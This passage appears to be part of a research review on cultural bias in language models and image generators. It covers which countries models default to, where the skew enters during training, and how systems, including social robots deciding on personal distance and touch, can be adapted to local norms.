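*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) examines which places language models describe when a question about culture names no country, such as a question in Russian about traditional dances. The study used 1,320 questions on 66 subjects, including family values, daily meals, film industries and political protests. Each question left the location open and told the model to choose one. The researchers translated the questions into 24 languages, put them to eight models, and used another model to identify the places in the answers. That model was right in 98% of the 264 cases used to check it.

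The language of the question had the strongest effect. Depending on the model, 43% to 78% of answers referred to a country where that language is official. Among the other countries, Japan and the United States came up most often. The table shows some of the combined results for the eight models, which answered 10,560 questions in each language.

| Language | References to the language's own countries, as a share of questions | References to Japan | References to the US |
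|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31% | 2,893 | Own country |
| Russian | 36% | 1,423 | 657 |
| Chinese | 48% | 2,064 | 1,460 |
| Korean | 59% | 1,064 | 1,308 |
| Swahili | 78% | 230 | 389 |
| Assamese | 83% | 41 | 53 |

In English, Japan had almost as many references as all the countries where English is an official language, which together had about 3,300. But the paper's title is exaggerated. GPT-4o mini and Command R chose the United States more often than Japan, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose them equally often. In the 22 languages that are official in neither country, Japan had about 10,400 references and the United States about 8,800. Each country led in 11 of these languages, and most of Japan's overall lead came from Chinese and Russian.

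The rankings also varied by subject. The United States led in geography and the economy, while Japan fell to third or fourth place in politics and history.

These results do not contradict the survey tests, because a model that describes Japanese tea ceremonies is not necessarily following Japanese norms. It could use Japan as its most frequent example of "culture" while its answers about right and wrong stay closer to American ones. The instruction to pick a place may have encouraged this by leading the model to choose somewhere with well-known customs. A user who asks how to behave at a funeral, without asking for a place, might get an answer that mentions no country.

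When models have to choose between cultures, they may favour the United Kingdom and the United States rather than Japan. *DiSCo* (2026) tested six models on choices among 12 cultures without giving them any information about the user. The United Kingdom received 18.2% of the choices and the United States 17.0%, about twice the 8.3% that each would get in an even split. DeepSeek V3.2's choices were the most concentrated, so a model's country of origin is again a poor guide to its defaults.

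The language of a question can also affect the cultural content of the answer. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) translated models' answers into English and asked another model which culture each one reflected. The answers tended to reflect the cultural context of the language used in the question. This helps many users, but a language is only a rough guide to where someone lives. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues counted any Spanish-speaking country as a match for a question in Spanish, so an answer about Spain would count as a success even if the user was Mexican.

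Models also mentioned fewer countries when answering in less common languages. On average, a model mentioned 157 countries in its English answers and 38 in its Amharic ones. Across the 24 languages, models tended to mention more countries in languages with more text in Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that developers use for training (a rank correlation of 0.84).

### Where the skew enters

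A base model is a language model before instruction tuning. If the skew came only from the pretraining text, the base model would be as skewed as the assistant built from it.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight base models with their tuned versions, using English questions rewritten as sentences to complete. The base models mentioned the United States often but spread their other references fairly evenly across countries. The tuned models concentrated much more on the United States and Japan, though six of the eight named more countries than their base versions.

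The researchers also tested OLMo, a family of open models whose developers release versions from several stages of training. The table scores how evenly each version spread its references across countries. A model would score 1 if it mentioned all countries equally often and 0 if it mentioned only one.

| Model | Base model | After training on example answers | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
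| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

In all four models, the largest drop came when developers trained the model on example answers. Later training changed the score less, and in the 32B model it reversed half the drop. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the example answers, not the original text.

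The comparison better supports a weaker conclusion. Tuned models tend to give more predictable answers than base models on many subjects. If tuning makes a model settle on its most likely answer, a slight lead for the United States or Japan in the original text could become a large one, even if the example answers favoured neither. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to check which countries appear in the example answers, or tune the same base model on examples that leave those countries out. The drop is also less consistent than the paper claims, since the score for one of the eight pairs, Gemma 2 9B, rose from 0.70 to 0.71. The results cover only English.

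The small change in the later stages is also weak evidence about how much raters influence a model. Preference data may have had little effect here because few of the rated answers concerned culture. It could still strongly affect how a model refuses a request or comforts someone, which raters from different societies may judge differently.

Two public datasets let developers check who prefers which answers. PRISM, released in 2024, links ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries to information about their backgrounds. Meta's Community Alignment, presented in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, covers raters in five countries.

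The cleanest way to test raters' influence would be to tune copies of one model on ratings from different groups, then give all the copies the same questions. The cooking-game study did something similar when it trained a separate agent on each group's play. Since the copies would share training text, example answers and instructions to raters, any consistent difference between them would have to come from the ratings.

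Local data may not contain everything a model needs, either. *CARE* (2025), a project that tunes models on people's preferences about cultural questions, also compared existing models on questions about China. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, did very well on social norms and on well-known people, places and things, but GPT-4o and Mistral Large were at least comparable on everyday common sense. The researchers suggest that people often leave such knowledge unstated in their own language. If so, even a large collection of Chinese text could contain few explanations of what Chinese readers already know, while a guidebook for foreigners might include them.

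### Skew added outside the model

Before an image generator draws a picture, a language model often rewrites the user's request to add detail. Users never see this step, but it causes some of the skew in commercial products. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) tested this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5.

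They wrote 280 short English requests, such as "a living room", and submitted each one without a country. They then named a place in each request and translated it into a language spoken there, using 31 combinations of place and language. A program converted the rewritten requests into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the researchers calculated

markedness = 1 − (similarity between the rewritten request with a place and the one without)

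The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, so the systems treated an unspecified living room as most like an American one. The United Kingdom had the second-lowest markedness. The highest score was 0.47, for requests in Finnish about Finland. Part of the gap may come from translation, because the requests about the United States and those that named no country were both in English. But Germany had the third-lowest markedness with requests in German, so translation cannot explain the whole ranking.

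A high score is not necessarily bad, since a living room in Finland should look different from one in Texas. The researchers therefore also checked which words the systems added. The systems added words like "chalet" and "snow" to requests about Switzerland almost regardless of the subject, and "birch" and "pine" to requests about Finland, even when they concerned advertising or politics. For Egypt, they added words including "pyramid" and "sphinx". By the researchers' measure, the Swiss and Nordic requests had the most repetitive vocabulary, so wealthy European countries received some of the strongest stereotyping.

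Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewriting affected the pictures by giving the original and rewritten requests to two image models that do not rewrite requests themselves. Only after rewriting did kangaroos and the outback become typical of pictures of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones typical of pictures of the United Kingdom. India was a partial exception, because the image models included items such as bindis and dhotis even when given the original requests. This is good evidence that the rewriting causes some of the stereotyping, though the main experiment covered only four English-speaking countries and one system's rewriting.

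### Everyday norms, including kissing

Two tests from 2025 deal with physical behaviour. *Mind the Gesture* covers gestures that offend people in some countries, and *EgoNormia* covers norms in first-person video. Both test whether a model can judge behaviour, which is easier than carrying it out with a robot's body.

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested four models on more ordinary conduct in 90 societies. More than 25,000 people had rated how appropriate behaviour was in 150 scenarios, each pairing one of 15 behaviours (such as talking, reading a newspaper, flirting or kissing) with one of ten situations. The researchers asked the models to predict each society's average rating for each scenario, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

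| Model | Size of differences between societies (survey = 1) | Correlation with the survey across societies | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

All four models underestimated the differences between societies. When the survey averages in two societies were one point apart, the models' estimates were typically less than half a point apart. The models were also poor at estimating which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. Even after allowing for random error in the survey and in the models' answers, the correlations between the estimates and the survey averages were only between 0.26 and 0.40. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model ranked and spaced the societies perfectly, and 0 that its estimates were no help.

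The models did best on kissing and flirting, and worst on behaviour such as talking and reading a newspaper. They were more accurate on behaviour that people tended to object to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people discuss differences of this kind more openly in writing. This fits the suggestion in *CARE* about unstated common sense. If they are right, a model learns most about the norms that people argue over. A robot that relied on a language model to judge what is polite might then predict where kissing causes offence, but not where people mind a stranger starting a conversation.

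The study had no questions about how close to stand or whether to hug a friend, so it gives only weak evidence about most kinds of touch. The ratings also measure what people think of others' behaviour, not what they do themselves. For example, someone who never kisses friends may not mind when others do.

Eriksson and colleagues then removed the name of the society from the question. In three of the four models, the resulting default ratings were closest to those the same model had given for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. But when the researchers ranked all 90 societies by how close their survey ratings were to each model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th. The defaults therefore seem to reflect how the models represent American norms, which differs from what Americans reported.

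Asking in the local language removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in differences between societies, depending on the model, but did not always make the remaining differences more accurate. Algeria and Saudi Arabia provided a useful check because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries, whether asked in English or Arabic. A model that treats Arabic as a sign of one culture would make this kind of mistake.

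The survey's participants were mostly students, which could have made the models look less accurate than they are. The researchers tested this by asking GPT-5 to predict students' ratings instead, and its estimates were barely more accurate. Errors were larger for less developed societies, but most of this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how much its ratings varied between scenarios.

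Models also make people's judgements look more alike than they are in other tasks. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) compared the morals that people and models drew from stories in 14 pairings of language and culture. The morals that models drew resembled people's, and human judges preferred them. But the models' answers varied much less between languages and relied on a smaller set of widely shared values. A developer who measured only how much people liked each answer would have missed this lack of variety.

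### How far the results can be trusted

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell raise one objection in a 2025 paper, *Randomness, Not Representation*. If a model's answers change whenever a researcher rewords the question, the test results may reflect the wording more than any values in the model. *Calibrated to Whom?* cites evidence that models can answer differently when they have to pick from a list than when they can write freely, and that small changes to a question can change which option they pick.

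Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, measured how much wording matters when models write freely. They asked 11 models to write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to neutral instructions. The researchers trained a simple program to tell the two sides apart, then used it to place the neutral passages on a scale between them. This showed whether a model's supposedly neutral text was closer to its own passages for the position or to those against it.

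About 88% of the variation came from differences between the ten prompts for the same model, topic and language. Some of this variation was reasonable, because the prompts differed in genre, phrasing and the aspect of the topic they covered. Still, a single passage is a poor guide to a model's position, and a survey test with only one version of each question could be misleading.

The averages were much more reliable. When the researchers split the passages in half and combined the models, the two halves gave nearly the same pattern across languages and topics, with a correlation of 0.93. For a single model, topic and language, the correlation was only 0.40. Researchers can therefore answer Khan and colleagues' objection by using many versions of each question and not drawing conclusions from a handful of answers. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, for example, uses ten variants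 of its instructions in each tone.

Language and its combinations with topic accounted for 62% of the remaining variation (itself 12% of the total), while everything to do with the choice of model accounted for 12% of that remainder. Switching from English to Thai therefore tended to shift the neutral text more than switching from one company's model to another's. The models also shifted in similar ways, with the average pattern of ten models correlating at 0.61 with the pattern of the eleventh.

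Changing the language of a prompt can bring in local examples, as in the Japan study, without bringing a model's political slant closer to local opinion. Amayuelas and colleagues tested whether differences in slant between languages matched differences in cultural values between societies, and found no more agreement than expected by chance.

Part of the language effect may also come from the translations. Replacing one neutral word with another in the same language, such as "about" with "regarding", shifted the neutral text by 0.163 units on the researchers' scale. Changing the language shifted it by 0.284, and changing the model by 0.085. The researchers did not have a second, independent translation of the prompts, which would show how much of the effect remains when the translation changes.

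Another objection is that names and wording can pass for cultural understanding. A story that mentions Grandma Li and the Moon Festival looks Chinese even if everything else in it would fit a story set in Ohio. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Beyond Surface Cues*, an audit of 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese. They collected the foods, places, festivals and other cultural details in the models' stories and news reports, then trained a program to guess which language each detail had come from.

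| Version of the detail | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 99% |
| Translated into English | 72% |
| Translated, with names removed | 56% |
| Expected from guessing at random | 33% |

Most of the program's advantage over guessing disappeared once it could no longer use the original language or names. A researcher who relied on the original wording would have greatly overestimated how distinct the three sets of stories were. But the program still did better than chance without the original language and names, so the stories also differed in other ways.

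The audit is weak evidence about most of the stories and reports, because only 6.6% of them contained a cultural detail that met the researchers' criteria. Feng and colleagues also used a language model to rate how relevant each detail was to each culture. On a seven-point scale, its ratings were within two points of a human's in only 64% of comparisons. Human raters also disagreed with one another, which suggests that there is often no single correct rating.

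A test of cultural skew needs a sensible target as well as stable results. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 20 tests of cultural knowledge and argue that many treat culture as a set of fixed facts or uniform values. Anthropologists see it as something that changes and that people act out in particular situations. The 45-country survey of touch supports their criticism, since country accounted for at most a quarter of the variation between individuals. A model that matched every national average would therefore still be wrong about many people. National averages are still useful for detecting skew, because variation within countries does not explain why a model is consistently much closer to one country's average than to another's.

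### The models tested

Many of these tests used models that were no longer the latest by the time the results came out.

| Source | Models |
|---|---|
| *The American Ghost in the Machine* | GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.1 and several older models |
| *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus |
| Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, main test | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Command R, DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Magistral Small, Qwen3-Next |
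| *DiSCo* | GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3n E4B |
| Eriksson and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek R1 and V3.1, Qwen3-32B, two Llama models, three Mistral models |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast, Kimi K2, Qwen Plus, Solar Pro 3, two Cohere models, two Mistral models |

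None of these tests includes the strongest public models as of December 2026, which were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The older models still matter because developers continue to build products on them. *Forty Questions* (2026) collected answers from 94 models between July and September 2026, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2.

The skew towards Western answers is more likely than the preference for Japan to hold for the newest models. Researchers have found default answers close to those of Western countries in several generations of models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5. The main test that found the preference for Japan covered only one generation and used mostly small or inexpensive models. Repeating it on the newest models would be fairly simple because the questions are the same for every model.

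## Methods for adapting a system to local norms

Adapting a system to a place can take as little work as adding one sentence to a chatbot's instructions, or as much as recording hundreds of people there. The easiest methods leave what the system learned unchanged and are meant to bring out a different part of it. With any method, the developer first has to decide what the system should do when local people disagree.

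### Three aims

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three aims for systems that serve people with different values. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.) A steerable model faithfully reflects a specified perspective. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a particular population does.

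Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether to kiss new acquaintances on the cheek in a city where 60% of people do. An Overton-pluralistic chatbot would explain both customs. A steerable one could give advice for a particular host, such as a colleague's conservative grandmother. A distributional one would say yes to 60% of travellers and no to the rest. That would be little help to a traveller, but it would suit a researcher simulating a survey of the city.

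A robot has to choose one distance when it approaches someone, so it needs to be steerable. Picking a distance at random in proportion to local habits would often put it too close or too far away. The distributional aim is still useful for testing the robot, because simulated pedestrians should vary as much as real ones do. The Overton aim suits a robot that has time to offer a choice, such as between helping a patient stand and calling a nurse.

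Each aim has a drawback. Presenting every view can give a fringe opinion false weight, and steering towards a broadly defined group can produce stereotypes. Matching a population means repeating its harmful views as often as its members express them. Sorensen and colleagues also note that randomness is unwelcome where a system's behaviour needs tight control.

A developer must also specify whose views count. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish between whole populations, countries or regions, and subgroups, and treat fitting a system to one person as a separate goal. They reviewed 70 works, 29 of which stated both an aim and a real group of people to compare the model with. Only four of these pursued the Overton aim, none of them for a particular country.

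### Naming the country in the prompt

Cultural prompting means telling a language model which country to answer for. Tao and colleagues tested it in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), using the ten questions that place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Cultural prompting brought GPT-4o's answers closer to local people's for 71% of countries and territories. On the map, the distance between the model's answers and Jordan's fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance from Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

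Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five models that anyone can download. They compared the sentence "You are a citizen of [country]" with instructions that a program found by trial and error. The program used a language model to write new wordings, measured how close each brought the answers to the survey results, and kept the best. The table shows the answers' average distance from the countries' own positions on the map, using the more successful of two search methods.

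| Model | No country named | Hand-written prompt | Automatic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The researchers tested the automatic prompts on countries that the program had not used in its search, but with the same ten questions, so the prompts may not help with other questions. Eren and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter distance on the map does not guarantee appropriate behaviour in an open conversation.

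How the prompt mentions the country also matters. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models for 13 countries. The table shows how much closer each type of prompt brought the answers to local people's, compared with asking in English without naming a country. Closeness is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and a negative number in the table means the answers moved further away.

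| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| The user says where they are from | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| The model answers as if from there | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| The model predicts a local person's answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, but it reduced GPT-5.4's gap by only about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Part of the remaining gap was unavoidable, because each model gave one answer to each question while people within every country disagreed. The gains were largest on topics such as religion and smallest on trust in institutions. There was little or no improvement for Britain, Canada and the United States, and Finland had similarly fared poorly with GPT-4o.

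Most chatbot users expect suitable advice rather than a predicted survey answer, and they mention at most where they live. This corresponds to the second row of the table, where the gains were small. A developer could have the model predict what local people would think and then use that prediction in its reply, but Wedgwood and colleagues did not test this.

A model told to answer for one country can also give answers that better match another's values. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, prompting models to answer for particular countries brought seven of eight closer to those countries overall. But when told to answer for France, all eight were closer to the United States than to France. GPT-5 was 159 points from France and 75 from the United States, although the questionnaire's adjustable constants make the exact distances uncertain.

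These tests mostly concern values, and the results may not carry over to everyday norms. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) examined rules of thumb for ordinary conduct. Raters judged human-written rules to be more specific to a culture than GPT-4's, and cultural prompting gave no significant advantage. GPT-4 is an old model, so newer ones may do better.

### Steering a model from the inside

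A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. In activation steering, researchers look for a pattern in these numbers that goes with a culture or value, then strengthen it while the model writes. Unlike prompting, this changes the activations directly, and it needs no retraining.

*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) shows that a language model's activations contain the information needed to distinguish between cultures. A simple program used the activations of Gemma 2 9B to identify which of 22 countries a statement about culture came from. It scored 53%, compared with 4.5% for guessing. Yet when the prompt named no culture, 60% of the model's answers were closest to the United States or the United Kingdom.

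It is hard to change one cultural value in a model without changing others. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, tried to shift three models along one dimension of the Inglehart–Welzel map and found that the models also shifted along the other. The same happened when they used prompts. People's answers to the survey questions behind the two dimensions are also correlated, so the link in the models may be accurate on average. But it will mislead in a country where the two dimensions are not related in the usual way.

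### Training on local data

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on local demonstrations or preferences. Unlike prompting or steering, it can teach the model things that the original data lacked. In the virtual-street experiment, for example, a path model trained in Tokyo made much smaller errors there than one trained in Saarbrücken.

A local model can do worse than a general one. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three small models built for particular languages. When the models were asked to predict local people's answers, the Arabic model moved 0.022 further from those answers, while GPT-5.4 moved 0.114 closer. The Russian and Hindi models moved 0.010 and 0.031 closer, compared with 0.081 and 0.093 for GPT-5.4. The difference may reflect the models' size and general ability more than their local knowledge, so a fairer test would tune copies of the same model.

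*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) adapts reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, to local norms. The method starts with a general reward model and tunes a separate copy for each of seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. The data came from PRISM, a public dataset of ratings from 75 countries.

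Their method uses the general model to choose which local preferences to learn from. It drops most of the pairs of answers on which the general model already agrees with the local rater. It then gives each remaining pair a weight:

weight = e^((score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer) / β), up to a maximum of 1

The scores come from the general model, and β is a setting close to 1. A pair gets a weight of about 0.37 if the rejected answer scores 1 point higher, and 0.05 if it scores 3 points higher.

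The table shows how often each version predicted which answer a local person preferred, averaged over the seven countries. The last column covers only the pairs the general model got wrong.

| Reward model | All pairs | Pairs the general model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 58.6% | 0% |
| Tuned on all local pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Tuned only on disagreements | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Tuned on selected and weighted pairs | 63.4% | 28.7% |

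Training only on disagreements made the model less accurate than random guessing. By a rough calculation from these averages, it was right on only about a third of the pairs the general model had got right. It had learned how each country differed from the general model but lost much of what the two had in common.

The full method avoided this, but it beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 1.3 percentage points and still got most of the distinctive local preferences wrong. One reason may be that the weighting treats a strong disagreement as a probable mistake or an extreme view, when some strong disagreements may be the clearest cultural differences in the data. Oh and colleagues warn that disagreement with a general model does not measure authentic cultural values, and that all their data was in English.

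### Separate or shared reward functions

Separate reward functions are easy to understand and correct, but each needs enough local data. Google's regional route models learned from millions of trips, while some countries in Oh and colleagues' study had little more than 20 raters.

A system can also learn one reward function that takes the group as an input, r(answer, group) instead of r(answer). It can then learn what the groups share from everyone's data and needs local data only for the differences. The same approach works with individuals. Oh and colleagues describe an earlier method, PAL, that represents each user as a mixture of a few typical sets of preferences, so the system needs only a few ratings from a new user to estimate their mixture. However, a small group may get a reward function learned mostly from larger groups' data, and if a person is given the wrong label, the system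 applies somebody else's preferences to them.

A developer without labels can have the model learn a range of scores for each answer, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) treats this approach as the other main family of methods for mixed preferences. When the range is wide, the system can ask the user.

A reward model can also list its criteria before judging answers. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained one to list cultural criteria and then choose between two answers. Training rewarded both the right choice and appropriate criteria, and performance rose by more than 10% on average over the original model. Local people could read and object to such criteria, which they cannot do when the model gives only a score.

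### Learning explicit values

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to make the reward function readable. The method first learns a separate reward for each named value, such as comfort or sustainability, from comparisons between courses of action. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much weight a person gives each value. A developer could then keep the meanings of the values and change only the weights for each locale.

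In a simulated firefighting task, the method recovered an agent's weights of 0.2 and 0.8 almost exactly. It was less accurate for simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network, because fast roads also saved fuel. For one driver who gave sustainability no weight, the method inferred a weight of 0.15, and it put the driver's weight for efficiency at 0.45 instead of 0.67. The learned weights still predicted 95% of the driver's preferences between random pairs of routes. But a developer who read them as a description of the driver's values would have been wrong, and the weights could fail in a city where fast roads waste fuel.

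The method also assumes that everyone in a society understands each value the same way, which may not hold in multicultural societies, according to the paper. If one group shows respect by keeping its distance and another by embracing, changing the weight on respect will not turn one behaviour into the other. The same team tested a related method on real choices in 2025, but so far only for single decisions, not sequences of actions.

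### Adding local rules

A developer can also leave the learned behaviour unchanged and add explicit rules on top of it. Suppose a robot trained in Germany moves to Singapore, where pedestrians keep left. The learned model scores the robot's possible paths, a rule removes those on the wrong side, and the robot takes the best remaining path. A developer can change the rule in minutes.

If a strict rule excludes every path, the robot stops moving. A softer rule subtracts points for each violation, so in a dense crowd the robot picks the path that breaks the rule least. Either kind of rule needs someone who can state the norm precisely, and even then it may not help much, as handwritten cultural knowledge showed no clear benefit in the CARESSES trial.

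### Learning the person

Since country explains only a minority of the variation in touch, and preferred distances vary widely among Croatians, a system should treat the locale as a starting guess and then learn from the person. A standard way to combine the two is Bayesian updating, which weights each source by how reliable it is:

new estimate = starting guess + *w* × (average observed distance − starting guess)

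*w* = *n* × spread² ÷ (*n* × spread² + noise²)

Here *n* is the number of observations, the spread is how much people in the locale differ, and the noise is how much one person varies from one occasion to the next.

Suppose a robot in Croatia starts from Hromatko and colleagues' pre-pandemic figures for strangers, an average distance of 109 cm with a spread of 29 cm. A woman walks up to it and stops 150 cm away. With an assumed noise of 20 cm, *w* is 841 ÷ 1,241, or 0.68, so the estimate moves 68% of the way from 109 to 150, to about 137 cm. After three such stops, *w* is 0.86 and the estimate is about 144 cm.

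The table compares this with a robot that wrongly starts from the American average of 89 cm, with the same spread.

| | At first contact | After one stop | After three stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian starting guess | 109 cm | 137 cm | 144 cm |
| American starting guess | 89 cm | 130 cm | 142 cm |
| Difference | 20 cm | 6 cm | 3 cm |

The locale therefore matters most when a robot first meets someone. A delivery robot that passes thousands of strangers once each depends heavily on a good starting guess, but a care robot that sees the same resident every day soon has little need for it. The calculation assumes that people keep the same distance from a robot as from a human stranger. If they do not, the starting guess should be based on the distance local people keep from robots.

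The robot can also account for one kind of mistake being worse than another. If each centimetre too close is three times as bad as each centimetre too far, the best distance is the one that 75% of people would find far enough. For a new Croatian, that is about 129 cm, or 20 cm more than the average. After the three stops at 150 cm, the estimate is more certain, so the margin shrinks to about 7 cm.

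### Asking before touching

In the distance example, the woman chose where to stop, so the robot learned from her without harming her. Touch is different because if a robot strokes a patient's arm to find out whether he likes it, and he does not, it has already harmed him, and stepping back will not undo that. He may also hide his discomfort, so the robot may not learn from the mistake.

For touch, asking and waiting are therefore methods of adaptation in their own right. Suppose a share *p* of people do not want a certain touch. An unwanted touch does harm *h*, and a question costs everyone a small annoyance *c*. If people answer honestly, asking is better whenever

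*p* × *h* > *c*

In the American experiment, a robot nurse touched 28 students to comfort them, and 10 of them would have preferred no touch. At that rate, asking first is worthwhile if an unwanted touch is more than 2.8 times as bad as a question. Of the 28 students it touched to clean their arm, only 1 objected, so an unwanted touch would have to be more than 28 times as bad. The probability *p* that a touch is unwanted therefore depends on the purpose of the touch. It may also differ between societies, as may how bad people find an unwanted touch or a question.

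A warning gives the patient no choice, so it cannot replace a question. In the same experiment, spoken warnings made the students' reactions worse. Nobody has shown that a question would do better, so a hospital should test the wording.

A robot can learn a resident's preferences without asking by waiting for the resident to act first. If the resident reaches for its hand, the robot can respond. If someone may later be unable to answer, such as a person with early dementia, staff can ask about their preferences in advance and record the reply.

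One objection is that caution is itself a cultural norm. A robot that waits for a request behaves more like the Japanese students in Hashimoto's study than the American ones. It could also deny some people the unrequested help that suits them best, as the research on Asian Americans suggests. A robot that stays 129 cm away may seem cold to an Argentine.

No default is neutral, so the better argument for caution is that some mistakes are easier to correct than others. A robot that stands too far away can come closer when someone beckons, but it cannot take back an unwanted hug. This argument does not always favour holding back. If a patient is about to fall, the robot should catch him without waiting for permission, because waiting is the mistake that cannot be undone.

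A system can also adapt how it asks to local habits. A robot could hold out a hand and wait instead of asking bluntly, which may suit people who prefer indirect communication. Where guests refuse food out of politeness, it could offer the food again. It should not treat a refusal of touch as politeness, because a mistake would do much more harm.

### Working out the locale

A system can guess which local norms apply from its location, the user's language or what the user says. Each clue suits different norms. Location is the best guide to which side of a corridor to take, because everyone there has to follow the same convention, but it is a poor guide to whether a visitor wants a hug.

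The language of a prompt can change a model's advice even when the user did not ask for that. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* gave models the same description of a friend's troubles in English and Chinese. In English, the models judged the friend's depression to be more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. An earlier study had found a similar difference among people, so the models may have been following real norms. But a bilingual user could get different advice about the same friend depending on which language they typed in.

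A system can also ask people directly what they prefer. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to question a person, help them reflect on their values and turn their answers into a reward function for that person alone. This takes effort, and people's stated attitudes can differ from their reactions, as they did in the touch experiment in Johannesburg and Liverpool. The system should therefore keep learning after the conversation.

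A migrant may keep the norms of his home country or adopt those of his new one, so a robot should revise its guess as it observes him. It doesn't need to decide which nationality he is. Suppose it meets a man who moved from Romania to Argentina, and gives equal chances to the two countries' norms. The average distance people keep is 140 cm in Romania and 79 cm in Argentina, so the robot should start near 110 cm, with a wider spread than for either country alone (about 42 cm, if people within each country vary as much as Croatians do). If he stops at 150 cm, the estimate rises to about 144 cm. If he has adopted Argentine habits and stops at 80 cm, it falls to about 83 cm.

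Mixed groups are harder to adapt to when one choice affects everyone. A robot can stand closer to one person than to another, but a ward has one lighting level and a lift has limited room. If nine Argentines and one Romanian had to share a single distance, minimising squared error would give 85 cm, far too close for the Romanian. Group Robust Preference Optimization instead minimises the error for the worst-served group, which would give about 110 cm, roughly 30 cm wrong for everyone. Choosing between these approaches is a question of fairness that more data will not settle.

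### Keeping up with change

In spring 2020, Croatians preferred to stay 142 cm from strangers on average. A robot that still used 109 cm as its starting guess would have come 33 cm too close to the average new person, even if it then learned each person's preference well. It needs to update its starting guess as well as its estimate for each person.

The robot could move its guess 5% of the way towards each new person's distance. It would then close half of the 33 cm gap after 14 people and about 90% after 45. Moving 20% each time would close half the gap after about three people, but every unusual passer-by would then shift the guess too much. With the pre-pandemic spread and noise, the guess would typically be off by about 12 cm even when norms were stable, compared with 6 cm at 5%.

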